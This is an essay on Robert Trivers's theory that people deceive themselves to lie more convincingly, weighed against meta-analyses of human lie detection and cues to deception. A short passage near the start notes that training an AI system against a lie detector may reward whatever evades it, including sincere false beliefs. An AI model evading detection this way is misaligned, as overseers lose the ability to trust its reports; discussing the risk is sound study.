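# Weak human lie detection and the case against adaptive self-deception

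## The theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others better

Self-deception means coming to hold a welcome false belief, or failing to learn an unwelcome truth, because of one's goals. For example, a man who likes to think he is a good driver forgets his near misses, and a smoker skips an article about lung disease. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about how people can do this. The American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers (1943–2026) asked why they would do it at all. In 1976, he first published his answer that people deceive themselves because someone who believes a falsehood can tell it more convincingly than someone who knows it is false.

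Trivers's theory requires that listeners can sometimes catch liars, because otherwise believing a lie would make it no safer to tell. Decades of experiments have found that people distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance, and critics think this removes the selection pressure the theory needs. The same reasoning applies to AI systems. A developer who trains one against a lie detector rewards whatever gets past the detector, which might include sincere false beliefs.

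### The puzzle of false beliefs

Biologists can easily explain why animals deceive each other. In *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, Trivers gave the journalist Gareth Cook a favourite example. Hundreds or thousands of tiny blister beetles link together to look like a female solitary bee. A male bee flies in to mate and carries the beetles off to their next host, so the benefit to the beetles is clear.

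Trivers told Cook that he became absorbed in the problem of self-deception in his early twenties, when he was reading Darwin and a close friend, who was training as a psychoanalyst, was reading Freud and talking constantly about denial and repression. Some of it sounded loony to Trivers, but he thought denial was plainly real. He wondered why natural selection would produce such fine eyes and ears and then distort the information from them before it reached the conscious mind. On Edge, a website where scientists discuss their work, he called this arrangement counter-intuitive after four billion years of selection.

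In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) argues that when more than one decision depends on the same information, it is better to keep the information accurate and adjust the decision. If you check the thermometer every morning and keep dressing too warmly, you could rig it to read 70° when it is 65°, or you could put on a sweater at 60° instead of 65°. Either change would fix how you dress. But the rigged thermometer would also read 35° on a night when it is 30°, so you would leave your potted plants outside and they would die.

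For self-deception to be adaptive, a false belief must bring a benefit that a change in the rule for acting on beliefs could not. Selection normally acts on what an animal does, so its beliefs matter only through its behaviour. An audience supplies the extra benefit because when other people watch a speaker for signs of what he really thinks, his beliefs have consequences that his words alone do not.

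### Trivers's answer

Trivers stated the theory in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He reasoned that if deceit is fundamental to animal communication, there must be strong selection to spot it. That selection should in turn favour a degree of self-deception, which makes some facts and motives unconscious so that they do not betray the deceiver "by the subtle signs of self-knowledge". Pinker, who quotes the sentence, thinks it may have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences. Trivers was describing an arms race in which better liars select for better detectors, who in turn select for liars who do not know that they are lying.

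Trivers gave a fuller version of the theory in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000). He proposed that a person stores true and false information at the same time, with the true version tending to be in the unconscious mind and the false one in the conscious mind. A drawing in the paper shows an eye looking in from outside. The observer sees the conscious mind and its products first, and only later the truth in the unconscious. On this view, the conscious mind is partly a social front.

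Trivers's central case was a lie told face to face about something the listener cares about. The listener can watch the speaker's eyes, listen to the quality of his voice and, if she can reach them, check his palms for sweat. These are cues, meaning anything in a speaker's behaviour or words that differs on average between lies and truths. Trivers argued that the cues come from stress, and that lying is stressful because it is dangerous: people and other animals often respond aggressively when they discover a deception. On this account, a speaker who does not know he is deceiving has no reason to feel that stress.

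Trivers listed four further settings in which he expected self-deception to flourish. The first was the small dishonest act that accompanies an honest activity. He gave his own example: for at least forty years he had been pocketing other people's pens, lighters and chalk without noticing, and he had recently taken a Jamaican school principal's keys off the desk between them. The second was self-promotion, as when 94% of professors place themselves in the top half of their profession. People also form biased theories of their own relationships, as when a husband and wife each claim to be the long-suffering altruist, and tell themselves flattering stories about their own motives. Nervous eyes and damp palms matter less in these cases than in face-to-face lies. The self-deceiver often gains a ready, honest-sounding denial of intent if someone challenges him.

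Trivers relied on an experiment by the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim as evidence that a mind can hold both the true and the false version of something at once. They played people recordings of voices, including the listener's own, and measured the galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that comes with sweating. The response is stronger when people hear their own voice than when they hear a stranger's. Some listeners denied that a recording was their own voice while their skin reacted as if it was, and when Gur and Sackeim interviewed them afterwards, almost all denied making this mistake. Listeners whom the experimenters had made to feel bad about themselves started denying their own voices, while those they had made to feel better started claiming other people's voices.

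The result supports two levels of storage, but it fits poorly with the rest of the theory. Trivers expected self-deception to remove signs such as sweaty palms, yet in this experiment sweat revealed the truth. The deniers had the strongest skin responses to every kind of voice. The finding does not refute Trivers, because recognising a voice differs from worrying about being caught in a lie, but it does suggest that the body can still react to a fact that has been pushed out of consciousness.

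### The 2011 statement and its three benefits

The version that most critics now address is by von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, which appeared with a set of published commentaries. William von Hippel is a social psychologist, and the article joined Trivers's logic to a large body of findings from that field. It claims three benefits for a person who deceives himself while deceiving someone else:

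- He avoids the cues that conscious deception produces and that might reveal his intent.
- He escapes the mental effort of lying, such as keeping the truth in mind while telling something else.
- He may face lighter punishment if the deception comes to light, since he can plead an honest mistake.

Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception lets people show more confidence than the facts warrant, which brings social advantages of its own.

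Von Hippel and Trivers also had to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on deception between two people, in which A intentionally gets B to believe something A knows to be false. If one person plays both roles, he must both believe and disbelieve the same thing, and fall for a trick he is knowingly playing. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind is divided enough to allow this, because conscious memories and attitudes can diverge from unconscious ones, and automatic processes from controlled ones.

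Pinker accepts this, but wants to keep the term for cases where the mind holds an accurate representation and a part with access to it controls what information reaches the other part. He considers a merely biased estimate an error, like a badly set thermostat. The definition at the head of this section is looser and also covers the smoker who never reads the article and so never learns the truth. The difference matters for lie detection because a person who has buried the truth might still leak some of it, which someone who never learned it can't do.

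### Whether a self-deceived speaker is lying

In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth who studies lie detection, read von Hippel and Trivers as arguing that self-deception makes people effective liars. He objected that people who believe their own stories are not lying.

He is right on the usual definition. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. A successful self-deceiver believes his false statements, so he is sincere and they are not lies. Trivers invited the complaint when he told Cook that self-deception means "lying to two individuals instead of one".

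The correction doesn't refute the theory, though, because a trait can have the function of misleading others without anyone intending to mislead. The blister beetles form that shape because beetles that formed it in the past got carried to new hosts, not because they plan to fool the bee. Similarly, people's tendency to misremember events in their own favour could have spread because it misled others to their advantage, even though they sincerely believe what they say.

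Two hunters might each falsely claim to have killed a deer alone. One knows that his cousin killed it, while the other has come to remember the kill as his own. Both mislead their listeners, but only the first is lying. Trivers claims that the second is caught less often or suffers less for it. Vrij's point is a warning to anyone testing this claim, because an experiment that compares deliberate lies with honest truths measures the first hunter's risk and includes nobody like the second.

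The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a later version of the theory in a 2016 blog essay, *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*. He argued that a strong desire to look good, combined with a limited ability to lie, can explain many apparent cognitive biases. He concluded that conscious beliefs do not seem to be even mostly optimised to track reality. The phrase "limited ability to lie" is ambiguous. It could mean that liars get caught, or that lying is tiring or unpleasant even when nobody notices. Only the first meaning depends on how good listeners are at detecting lies.

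### The argument in six steps

Laid out in full, the main argument runs as follows.

1. Deceiving other people often pays.
2. People who lie consciously give off cues.
3. Listeners read those cues well enough to catch lies that would otherwise succeed.
4. Getting caught is costly.
5. Believing the falsehood removes the cues.
6. What the believer saves by escaping detection is worth more than what the false belief costs him.

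If all six conditions hold, natural selection should favour some self-deception. Few people dispute the first. To support the fourth, Trivers could point out that animals react aggressively when they discover a cheat. In Gur and Sackeim's study, people who denied hearing their own voice still sweated, which suggests that the fifth is less secure than it looks.

The sixth is a matter of degree, and self-deception does have costs. According to Trivers, the general ones are a mistaken picture of reality, especially social reality, and an inefficient, fragmented mind. His own pilfering had stopped doing him any good. He stole chalk from himself while lecturing and then had none left to write with. Other costs are far worse. Trivers told Cook that before an Air Florida flight crashed outside Washington, the pilot had played down the danger and then, during take-off, explained away the warnings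 his co-pilot was pointing out.

Research on lie detection casts doubt on step 3. If listeners cannot read the cues to deception, liars lose little by showing them and gain little from a belief that removes them. Von Hippel and Trivers are vulnerable to this objection because they open their case with the claim that self-deception evolved "by allowing people to avoid the cues to conscious deception", and treat the saved effort and lighter punishment as additional advantages. Pinker, who admires the theory, writes that self-deception is adaptive "only when a deception-detecting audience is in the loop". Von Hippel and Trivers accordingly argued that people are quite good at detecting lies. Vrij replied that they gave no evidence for this, that the published research contradicts it, and that their reasons for setting that research aside were unconvincing.

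Two rates describe how a listener judges statements. The hit rate is the share of lies she judges to be lies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truthful statements she judges to be lies. Suppose she hears 50 lies and 50 truths, and judges 24 of the lies and 20 of the truths to be lies. Her hit rate is 48% and her false-alarm rate is 40%. She has judged 24 lies and 30 truths correctly, so her accuracy is 54%.

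Chance accuracy is the score she could expect if her judgements had nothing to do with which statements were lies. With equal numbers of lies and truths it is 50%, however suspicious or trusting she is: if she believed everybody she would catch no lies, accuse no honest speakers, and still be right half the time. What shows that she is picking something up is the gap between her two rates, here eight percentage points. For equal numbers of lies and truths,

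accuracy = 50% + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2,

which again gives 54%. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, put real listeners at about the same figure.

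## How accurately people detect lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, about forty people watch video clips of sixteen strangers. Each clip lasts a little under a minute. Half the speakers are lying, usually on the experimenter's instructions, and half are telling the truth. After each clip, viewers must choose "lie" or "truth" without asking questions or checking facts. These figures are medians from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo that later researchers use as their benchmark.

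Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, in which 24,483 listeners judged 4,435 speakers. They left out listeners who had special training, used a polygraph or already knew the speaker, so their results describe unaided judgements of strangers. The listeners were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

People in these experiments disbelieved liars almost half the time and honest speakers 39% of the time. Lying therefore made a speaker about eight percentage points less likely to be believed, and believing his own story could at most have removed that difference.

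Accuracy varies little between studies. Listeners were right more than half the time in over three quarters of the 292 samples that used a simple lie-or-truth choice, but they passed 60% in fewer than one sample in seven. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, and the results far from the average came from studies with few judgements. Researchers do not seem to have hidden awkward results, since about a third of the documents were unpublished and accuracy in them was nearly the same as in the published ones (53.8% against 53.2%).

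### Why Bond and DePaulo call the ability nontrivial

Bond and DePaulo argue against concluding that people cannot detect lies, mainly because the effect size, d, is about .40. For lie-or-truth choices, d is the difference between the percentage of truths that listeners believed and the percentage of lies they believed, divided by the standard deviation across listeners, which measures how much their scores typically differ. A d of .40 is larger than about 60% of the effects in a compilation of 474 research literatures in social psychology, but less than half the size reported by earlier reviews, which covered far fewer studies.

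The statistic d′ comes closer than this number does to measuring the distance between lies and truths themselves. It is the difference between the average apparent honesty of truths and that of lies, divided by the spread in apparent honesty from one statement to the next. In these experiments it averaged .24. If apparent honesty follows two bell curves, one for lies and one for truths, a d′ of .24 means that the curves overlap by about 90%, and even a listener who used the best possible cut-off between them would be right only 55% of the time.

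The size of d also depends on the length of the test. Suppose every listener would believe 61% of truths in the long run. If each judges eight truths, chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If each judges eighty, the standard deviation falls to about five. Since d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, the longer test produces a larger d even though the listeners are no better at detecting lies.

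The effect size d does show that the small advantage over guessing is real. Bond and DePaulo, giving more weight to the more precise studies, put average accuracy at 53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.3% to 53.6%. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) write in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* that it is "factually incorrect to round 54% down to mere chance". Trivers's argument requires people to have some ability to detect lies, and they do. But how d ranks among other findings in social psychology has no bearing on the danger to a liar, which depends on the eight-point gap and on what happens to him when a listener disbelieves him.

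### Sound, silent pictures and high stakes

Experiments suggest that watching a speaker's eyes is of little use in detecting lies, although Trivers imagined a listener who attends to both the eyes and the quality of the voice. In 50 studies that presented statements in more than one medium, Bond and DePaulo found that people were consistently worse at telling lies from truths when they had only silent video. Across the whole literature, accuracy was 50.5% for silent video, 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for sound and picture together. Viewers who saw only the speaker's face or only the body did no better than chance.

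Written transcripts also led to more accurate judgments than silent video, and did not differ significantly from sound recordings or video with sound. The evidence is weaker here, because only ten comparisons involved transcripts and silent video, but it suggests that much of what listeners pick up is in the words. That fits poorly with a theory that began with nervous eyes and sweaty palms. It is more compatible with von Hippel and Trivers's second benefit, saved mental effort, since someone struggling to keep a false story straight might well tell it worse.

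Laboratory studies may understate how well people detect lies, because students telling harmless lies have no reason to be nervous. Bond and DePaulo tested this in two ways. In 20 studies the experimenters had varied how much the speakers wanted to be believed, and motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to tell from their truths (d = .17). Bond and DePaulo also compared all the studies with motivated speakers to all those without. Listeners were right 53.9% of the time in the first group and 53.4% in the second, a difference well within chance. The comparison within the 20 studies is better controlled, because studies that differ in motivation differ in many other ways too. Higher stakes therefore probably do make lies slightly easier to detect.

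High stakes also make honest people look dishonest. Viewers of silent video judged 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful but only 47% of motivated ones, though motivation had no effect on how truthful people sounded. Bond and DePaulo explain this by a stereotype of the liar as a tormented person who fidgets and looks away. Anyone who fears he won't be believed may resemble that stereotype, whether or not he is lying. If they are right, sincerely believing a story does not fully protect a person from looking dishonest. A man who honestly remembers killing the deer alone, but knows that his standing in the camp depends on the story, might look as dishonest as a man who made it up.

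Listeners were also somewhat more accurate when speakers had no time to prepare. They did better when they had already seen or heard the speaker, with 55.9% correct against 52.3% in studies that directly compared familiar and unfamiliar speakers. No condition that Bond and DePaulo examined raised average accuracy far above 54%.

### Whether some people are good at it

A minority of people could be excellent at detecting lies even though the average accuracy is 54%. If so, a liar would have to fear those few, however gullible everyone else was.

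In 19 studies where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, Bond and DePaulo found no difference in accuracy between the two groups. The experts included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials, job interviewers and auditors. Across the wider literature, experts were more sceptical than other people, which made them more likely to disbelieve truths as well as lies. In *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, which covered 108 studies with 16,537 participants, Aamodt and Custer (2006) found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than students and other citizens. Accuracy was also unrelated to a person's age, sex, education, experience or confidence. Experience may teach people so little because the cues to lying are weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, attribute low accuracy mainly to this weakness.

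Aamodt and Custer caution that the tasks may have been too artificial to show what professionals can do. A detective can normally notice when a story makes no sense, a suspect dodges a question or two witnesses disagree, but a one-minute clip offers few chances to do this.

Listeners' scores vary widely, but a short test produces such variation even among people of equal ability. Suppose forty-one listeners each have a 54% chance of judging any statement correctly, and each judges sixteen statements. On average, about one of them will get thirteen or more right, a score of at least 81%. An experimenter who tested the group only once would probably mistake that listener for a gifted lie detector.

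In 2008 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, to separate ability from luck. They estimated how widely scores would spread through random error alone and subtracted that from the spread observed in 247 samples. The remaining spread, which reflected real differences in ability, was small: the standard deviation in the percentage of lies that people detected was below one percentage point. The best scores were no better than luck would produce. People differed much more in how readily they believed others.

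A few results suggest that some people can detect lies well. In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who scored over 80% in the first of two assessments. Testing people twice helps distinguish skill from luck, because lucky scores seldom repeat. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) reports on university students tested in two sessions a week apart. Their performance was highly consistent when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but showed no significant correlation between sessions when they judged adults' true and invented accounts. There may therefore be rare experts and stable skill at certain narrow tasks, but this does not make lying to ordinary listeners dangerous.

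Speakers, by contrast, differ a great deal in how easy they are to read. According to Levine and colleagues, the 2008 meta-analysis found about seven times as much spread among speakers as among listeners. They found a smaller gap in a group of 50 people who each answered eight short questions, on subjects such as a favourite holiday destination or a parent's job, and then judged everyone else's answers. The standard deviation in accuracy was eight percentage points across speakers and three across listeners. Almost anyone can read people who look honest when they are honest and dishonest when they lie, but listeners do worse than chance when judging people whose manner is misleading.

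The variation in how easily speakers are caught lying matters more to Trivers's theory than the lack of expert listeners does. Self-deception is supposed to protect speakers, and selection can favour a protective trait only if this variation exists, which it clearly does. But a speaker with an open, friendly manner seems honest whatever he says, so he is protected without having to believe his own lies.

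### Truth bias and the share of lies

Truth bias is the tendency to judge most statements truthful, whether or not they are. Levine credits McCornack and Parks with introducing the term in 1986. In Bond and DePaulo's data, listeners judged about 56% of statements truthful although normally only half were, which is why they did better on truths than on lies. People were even more trusting when they judged someone they were talking to. Bond and DePaulo suspect that the bias is stronger in daily life, because an experimenter forces people to ask whether a statement is a lie, a question that seldom comes up in ordinary conversation.

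Because listeners recognise truths more often than lies, their accuracy depends on the mixture they face:

accuracy = share of lies × hit rate + share of truths × (1 − false-alarm rate).

When half the statements are lies, listeners judge about 54% of them correctly. If nobody lied, the same listeners would be right about 61% of the time, and if everybody lied, 47%. Serota, Park and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction directly in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varying the proportion of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the proportion of honest statements (average r = .61), both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. It rose because listeners heard more of the statements they usually judge correctly, not because they became more perceptive.

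The share of lies also determines how much an accusation is worth. Suppose a listener with a 47% hit rate and a 39% false-alarm rate hears 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. She correctly judges 47 of the lies to be lies, and wrongly judges 351 of the 900 truths to be lies. That makes 398 accusations, of which 47 are right:

47 / (47 + 351) ≈ 12%.

Before she judges a statement, the probability that it is a lie is 10%. If she judges it a lie, the probability rises to about 12%, and if she judges it truthful, the probability falls to about 9%. The table shows the same calculation for other mixtures of lies and truths, assuming her two rates stay fixed.

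| Share of lies | Her accuracy | Accuracy of someone who believes everybody | Probability that a statement she judges a lie is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 25% | 58% | 75% | 29% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% | 92% |

When lies are rare, a listener would be right far more often if she ignored her impressions and believed everybody than if she relied on them. Truth bias can therefore be sensible for people who live among mostly honest speakers. More suspicion would not help much. Bond and DePaulo found that listeners tended to disbelieve more of the truths in studies where they caught more of the lies (r = −.53).

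These numbers are reassuring for a liar. A listener who knew her own error rates would hardly change her mind about a man because he seemed to be lying. She might still act on a weak suspicion if trusting a liar would ruin her, as when a stranger asks for her savings. Small differences in demeanour could then harm a liar a good deal, but they would harm honest strangers nearly as much.

### Whether the figure has moved

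Research from 2025 and 2026 gives no reason to raise the accuracy estimate. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the 2006 meta-analysis, focusing on truth bias and the practice of using equal numbers of lies and truths. It uses the same data, so it cannot show whether listeners in newer studies do better.

New experiments have found accuracy at or below the old average. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people to judge eight statements each about a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime, that the speaker had either lived through or invented. Participants were right about 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, or 49% overall. They could not tell the two apart, since they judged slightly more of the truths (41%) than of the lies to be false. Accuracy did not depend on whether they watched a video with sound,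 heard a recording or read a transcript. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) tested 221 adults aged 18 to 36 and 109 aged 55 to 91. Both groups performed at around chance and overestimated their ability.

Bogaard and colleagues' result is too uncertain to show that accuracy has fallen to 50%, because they used statements from only 14 speakers. If speakers vary as much as they did in the group of 50, the choice of those 14 could shift the average by two points or more in either direction. Levine and colleagues report 55% accuracy for the group of 50, based on 19,348 judgements, nearly twice as many as in any single experiment in the 2006 meta-analysis. Their simulations show why the amount of data matters, and they advise readers to distrust any result below 45% or above 65% if it rests on fewer than 500 judgements or on just a few speakers.

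The 54% figure may not apply beyond these experiments. Levine and colleagues warn that it shows only that people detect lies poorly under conventional experimental conditions, and Wright and colleagues (2012) caution that the finding that everyone is equally poor at it may also be limited to those conditions. Outside the laboratory, listeners may know the speaker, ask questions or learn the facts later.

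Even if the figure holds for most conversations, it describes only people today. Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars and listeners may have reached an equilibrium. If liars were much better, fewer people would bother to tell the truth, and if listeners were much better, few would try to lie. An arms race like the one Trivers described could end with listeners barely above chance, because the liars they used to catch left fewer descendants. So weak detection today is compatible with strong selection on liars in the past. But that selection need not have produced self-deception, because liars who learned to control their faces and voices would be just as hard to catch.

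## Why liars give little away

Listeners might detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong cues, such as watching a speaker's eyes instead of attending to his story. Or liars might behave so much like honest people that there are few cues to find. The first explanation is better for Trivers's theory, because anyone who learned the right cues could catch conscious liars, and believing the lie would protect them. Under the second, believing the lie would conceal little, because conscious liars already give little away.

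### How lies differ from truths

*Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, covered 1,338 estimates of 158 cues. On average, liars were less forthcoming than honest speakers, told less convincing stories and seemed more tense. Their stories also had fewer small flaws and odd details. Many behaviours had little or no connection with lying.

Even the best cues were weak. Their strength is measured by d, the gap between the average lie and the average truth, divided by the typical spread among statements. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the 26 cues from the review that researchers had studied at least ten times. The strongest were a lack of detail and an uncertain manner, each with a d of 0.30. Seeming nervous had a d of 0.27, and a high-pitched voice 0.21. Eighteen of the 26 had no statistically significant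 link with lying. Among them were eye contact (0.01) and smiling (0.00), although researchers had tested each about thirty times. Pupil dilation had a higher d, 0.39, but fewer studies had tested it.

If a cue follows two bell curves of equal width, one for lies and one for truths, a listener who relied on it alone and chose the best cut-off would have an accuracy of

Φ(d / 2),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Detail alone would make her right 56% of the time and pitch alone 54%, which is about what people achieve with everything in front of them.

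In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond suggest two reasons why liars behave only slightly differently from honest speakers. People lie often in daily life, so they get plenty of practice. Honest speakers also want to be believed, so they work at making a good impression just as liars do.

### What listeners go by

In 51 of the 58 countries covered by a 2006 survey, people mentioned a liar's gaze more often than any other sign, although eye contact has almost nothing to do with lying. People often do not know what guides their own judgements, so their answers may not show that they rely on the wrong cues. Hartwig and Bond therefore compared listeners' judgements with how the speakers had behaved.

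They first correlated each of 66 cues, across 153 groups of speakers, with how dishonest listeners thought the speakers were. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Listeners distrusted people who seemed incompetent (r = .59) or whose accounts seemed inconsistent (r = .49). Eye contact mattered much less (r = −.15), although people in surveys say it matters.

Hartwig and Bond then compared these correlations with DePaulo and colleagues' data on actual lying. The table gives some results from *Why do lie-catchers fail?* A minus sign means that liars, or people listeners thought were lying, showed less of the cue.

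| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −.20 | −.37 |
| Plausibility | −.11 | −.47 |
| Inconsistent or ambivalent account | .19 | .49 |
| Uncertain voice | .14 | .43 |
| Nervousness | .12 | .30 |
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Arm movements | −.19 | .37 |

Among the 57 cues with enough data, those that listeners took as signs of lying tended to be real signs of it (r = .59). But listeners gave the cues too much weight: the average strength of a cue, ignoring its sign, was .25 for judgements and .09 for lying. After Hartwig and Bond scaled down the judgements to correct for this, only arm movements still differed significantly between judgements and lying. Listeners took them as a sign of lying, but liars moved their arms less.

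The two columns in this comparison came from different studies, which might have distorted it. Hartwig and Bond repeated the comparison with 25 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured both, and found a closer match (r = .72). Listeners were also more accurate in the studies where the match was closer.

### The lens model

To find out how much each weakness costs, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. A doctor judges whether a patient has cancer from his symptoms, and a listener judges whether a speaker is lying from his words and manner. The model splits accuracy into three parts:

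accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgement) × G.

- R(lying) is how well the cues, in their best combination, predict whether the speaker is lying.
- R(judgement) is how well the same cues predict whether listeners think he is lying.
- G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. It is 1 if listeners give the cues the right weights relative to one another.

Accuracy here is the correlation between lying and being judged a liar, not a percentage. Hartwig and Bond took a value of .21 from earlier research, and estimated R(lying) at .36 from 59 groups of speakers and R(judgement) at .63 from 30. Dividing .21 by the product of the other two gives a G of .93, so that

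.21 = .36 × .63 × .93.

Listeners detect lies poorly mostly because the cues are weak. If they weighted the cues perfectly, their accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If they also applied those weights with perfect consistency, it would reach its maximum of .36. When people judge things other than lies, the cues predict the truth much better, with an average R of .80. If lying were that predictable, the same listeners would reach .47 without improving their judgment.

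G is the least certain figure, because Hartwig and Bond did not measure it directly and any error in the other three figures affects it. The formula also assumes that listeners pick up nothing useful beyond the cues that researchers measured. When Hartwig and Bond relaxed this assumption, using figures typical of other fields, G fell to between .73 and .86. Even at .73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about .27.

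Attempts to train people in the right cues also suggest that liars give little away. Levine reports that in a 2003 meta-analysis, training raised accuracy from 54% to 58%. In experiments that he and others published in 2005, listeners scored 50% without training, 56% after training in useless cues, and 58% after training in cues that did separate the lies from the truths in those recordings. Most of the gain seems to have come from being trained at all. If ignorance of the right cues were the main problem, real training should have helped far more than sham training.

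### Whether the cues are even as strong as reported

The published figures probably overstate how strong the cues are. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Timothy Luke used simulations to show that publication bias, small studies and small numbers of estimates could greatly inflate the cues' apparent strength. A small study can detect a weak cue only if chance exaggerates it, so if journals prefer positive results, they will publish the exaggerated ones.

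The history of the field fits this account. The first large meta-analysis, in 1981, put the effect size (d) for vocal pitch at 2.26, which would make pitch alone an excellent lie detector. By 2003 the figure was 0.21. Levine found the same pattern across cues, with the most frequently tested ones tending to be the weakest.

Most studies find some cue that separates lies from truths, but the next study finds a different cue, or finds the same one pointing the other way. One of the training experiments used recordings of two speakers, who each told four truths and four lies. Three of the four cues that earlier research had linked to lying did separate the lies from the truths, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. The two speakers also differed from each other far more than their lies differed from their truths. When researchers average over many such speakers, opposite effects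 cancel out.

Liars may also suppress the signs that listeners expect. In a game described by the University of Edinburgh, players could lie whenever they liked, and researchers coded more than 1,100 utterances for 19 possible cues, such as pauses and shifts in gaze. Listeners reacted to the familiar signs of lying within a few hundred milliseconds, but speakers gave those signs more often when telling the truth. This is harder to reconcile with Hartwig and Bond's finding that people seldom rely on the wrong cues, though it agrees with their view that liars are hard to read.

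### What a statistical model can find

A listener might miss information that a computer could extract from the same statements. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) pooled 144 samples (26,866 statements) in which researchers had used statistical models to predict lying from two or more cues. They left out machine learning, so the models are fairly simple equations that add up cues such as amount of detail and voice pitch.

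The equations' predictions correlated .52 with lying on the statements used to build them. That figure overstates their accuracy, because an equation fitted to a set of statements also fits chance patterns in them. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to .42 on new statements, which corresponds to an accuracy of 68%. Human listeners are right about 54% of the time, so individual listeners do seem to miss some signs of lying.

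Part of the difference arises because the analyst who builds an equation already knows which statements are lies and has many examples from the same situation, while a listener who meets a stranger has neither advantage. Listeners are also inconsistent. A single listener may weight the cues sensibly on the whole but apply them erratically. The lens model used group measures, such as the percentage of listeners who thought a speaker was lying, and averaging over a group evens out these individual inconsistencies. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, found that people do better when they rely on the best available cue and ignore the rest, which suggests that they lose some accuracy when they try to combine cues.

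Levine doubts that the equations would work elsewhere. In a typical sample, the best single cue correlated .43 with lying, but no cue comes close to that across studies. An equation from one study would therefore probably do much worse on other people's lies in other circumstances. The estimate of 68% allows for sampling error, but it assumes that the new statements resemble the old ones.

The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke ran into this problem when studying deceptive public appeals by people who may have committed murder. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, her earlier research had predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy by combining facial signs, such as a raised eyebrow or a smile, with the number of words and the use of tentative phrases like "I guess". The findings did not carry over when she tested them on new cases.

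Lies leave traces, but the traces seem to depend on the speaker and the situation. Someone who had heard many people talk about the same thing, and had later learned which of them were lying, might make good use of these traces, but a stranger could not.

### What this means for Trivers

Ordinary listeners disbelieve lies eight percentage points more often than truths, so believing a falsehood can lower a speaker's chance of being disbelieved by at most eight points. The lens model suggests that better-informed listeners would not widen this gap by much. A detector as accurate as the 68% equations, if it made both kinds of error equally often, would catch 68% of lies and wrongly accuse 32% of honest speakers, a gap of 36 points. Self-deception would help a speaker much more against such a detector, but people would need a great deal of feedback about one kind of lie to become that accurate.

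Self-deception might also leave some of the most useful cues in place, because they are in the story itself. Believing a lie should make a speaker less tense and less uncertain, but it does not make the story more plausible or supply its details. A hunter who falsely believes he killed a deer cannot say where the arrow struck unless his memory invents that too.

A defender of Trivers could reply that the cues are faint because people already deceive themselves. On this view, the liars who would have given themselves away no longer know that they are lying, so researchers are studying people whom self-deception has already made hard to detect.

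The experiments test this reply fairly directly, because most of the liars in them are following instructions. A student told to describe a holiday she never took knows that she didn't take it. Hartwig and Bond counted only statements meant to make someone believe what the speaker thought was false, and excluded honest reports of false memories. These speakers knew they were lying and still gave little away, so people can evidently hide most of what they know without believing their own lies.

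This argument has a gap, because experimenters choose what participants lie about. Few people have any reason to deceive themselves about a holiday, but they have better reasons to do so about their loyalty, abilities or motives. Perhaps listeners would detect conscious lies about those matters. Participants who are told to lie also need not feel guilty, and they face little of the danger that Trivers thought made lying stressful.

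The evidence that higher stakes make lies easier to detect is mixed. *Cues to deception* reports stronger cues when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially when self-image rather than money was at stake. In the 2014 analysis, however, the equations did about equally well with highly motivated speakers (R = .55) and those with no special motivation (R = .54). The highly motivated group included only 16 samples, but most of its lies were attempts to cover up a crime, told in real settings such as criminal investigations. Hartwig and Bond suggest, much as Bond and DePaulo did, that the pressure affects honest speakers too.

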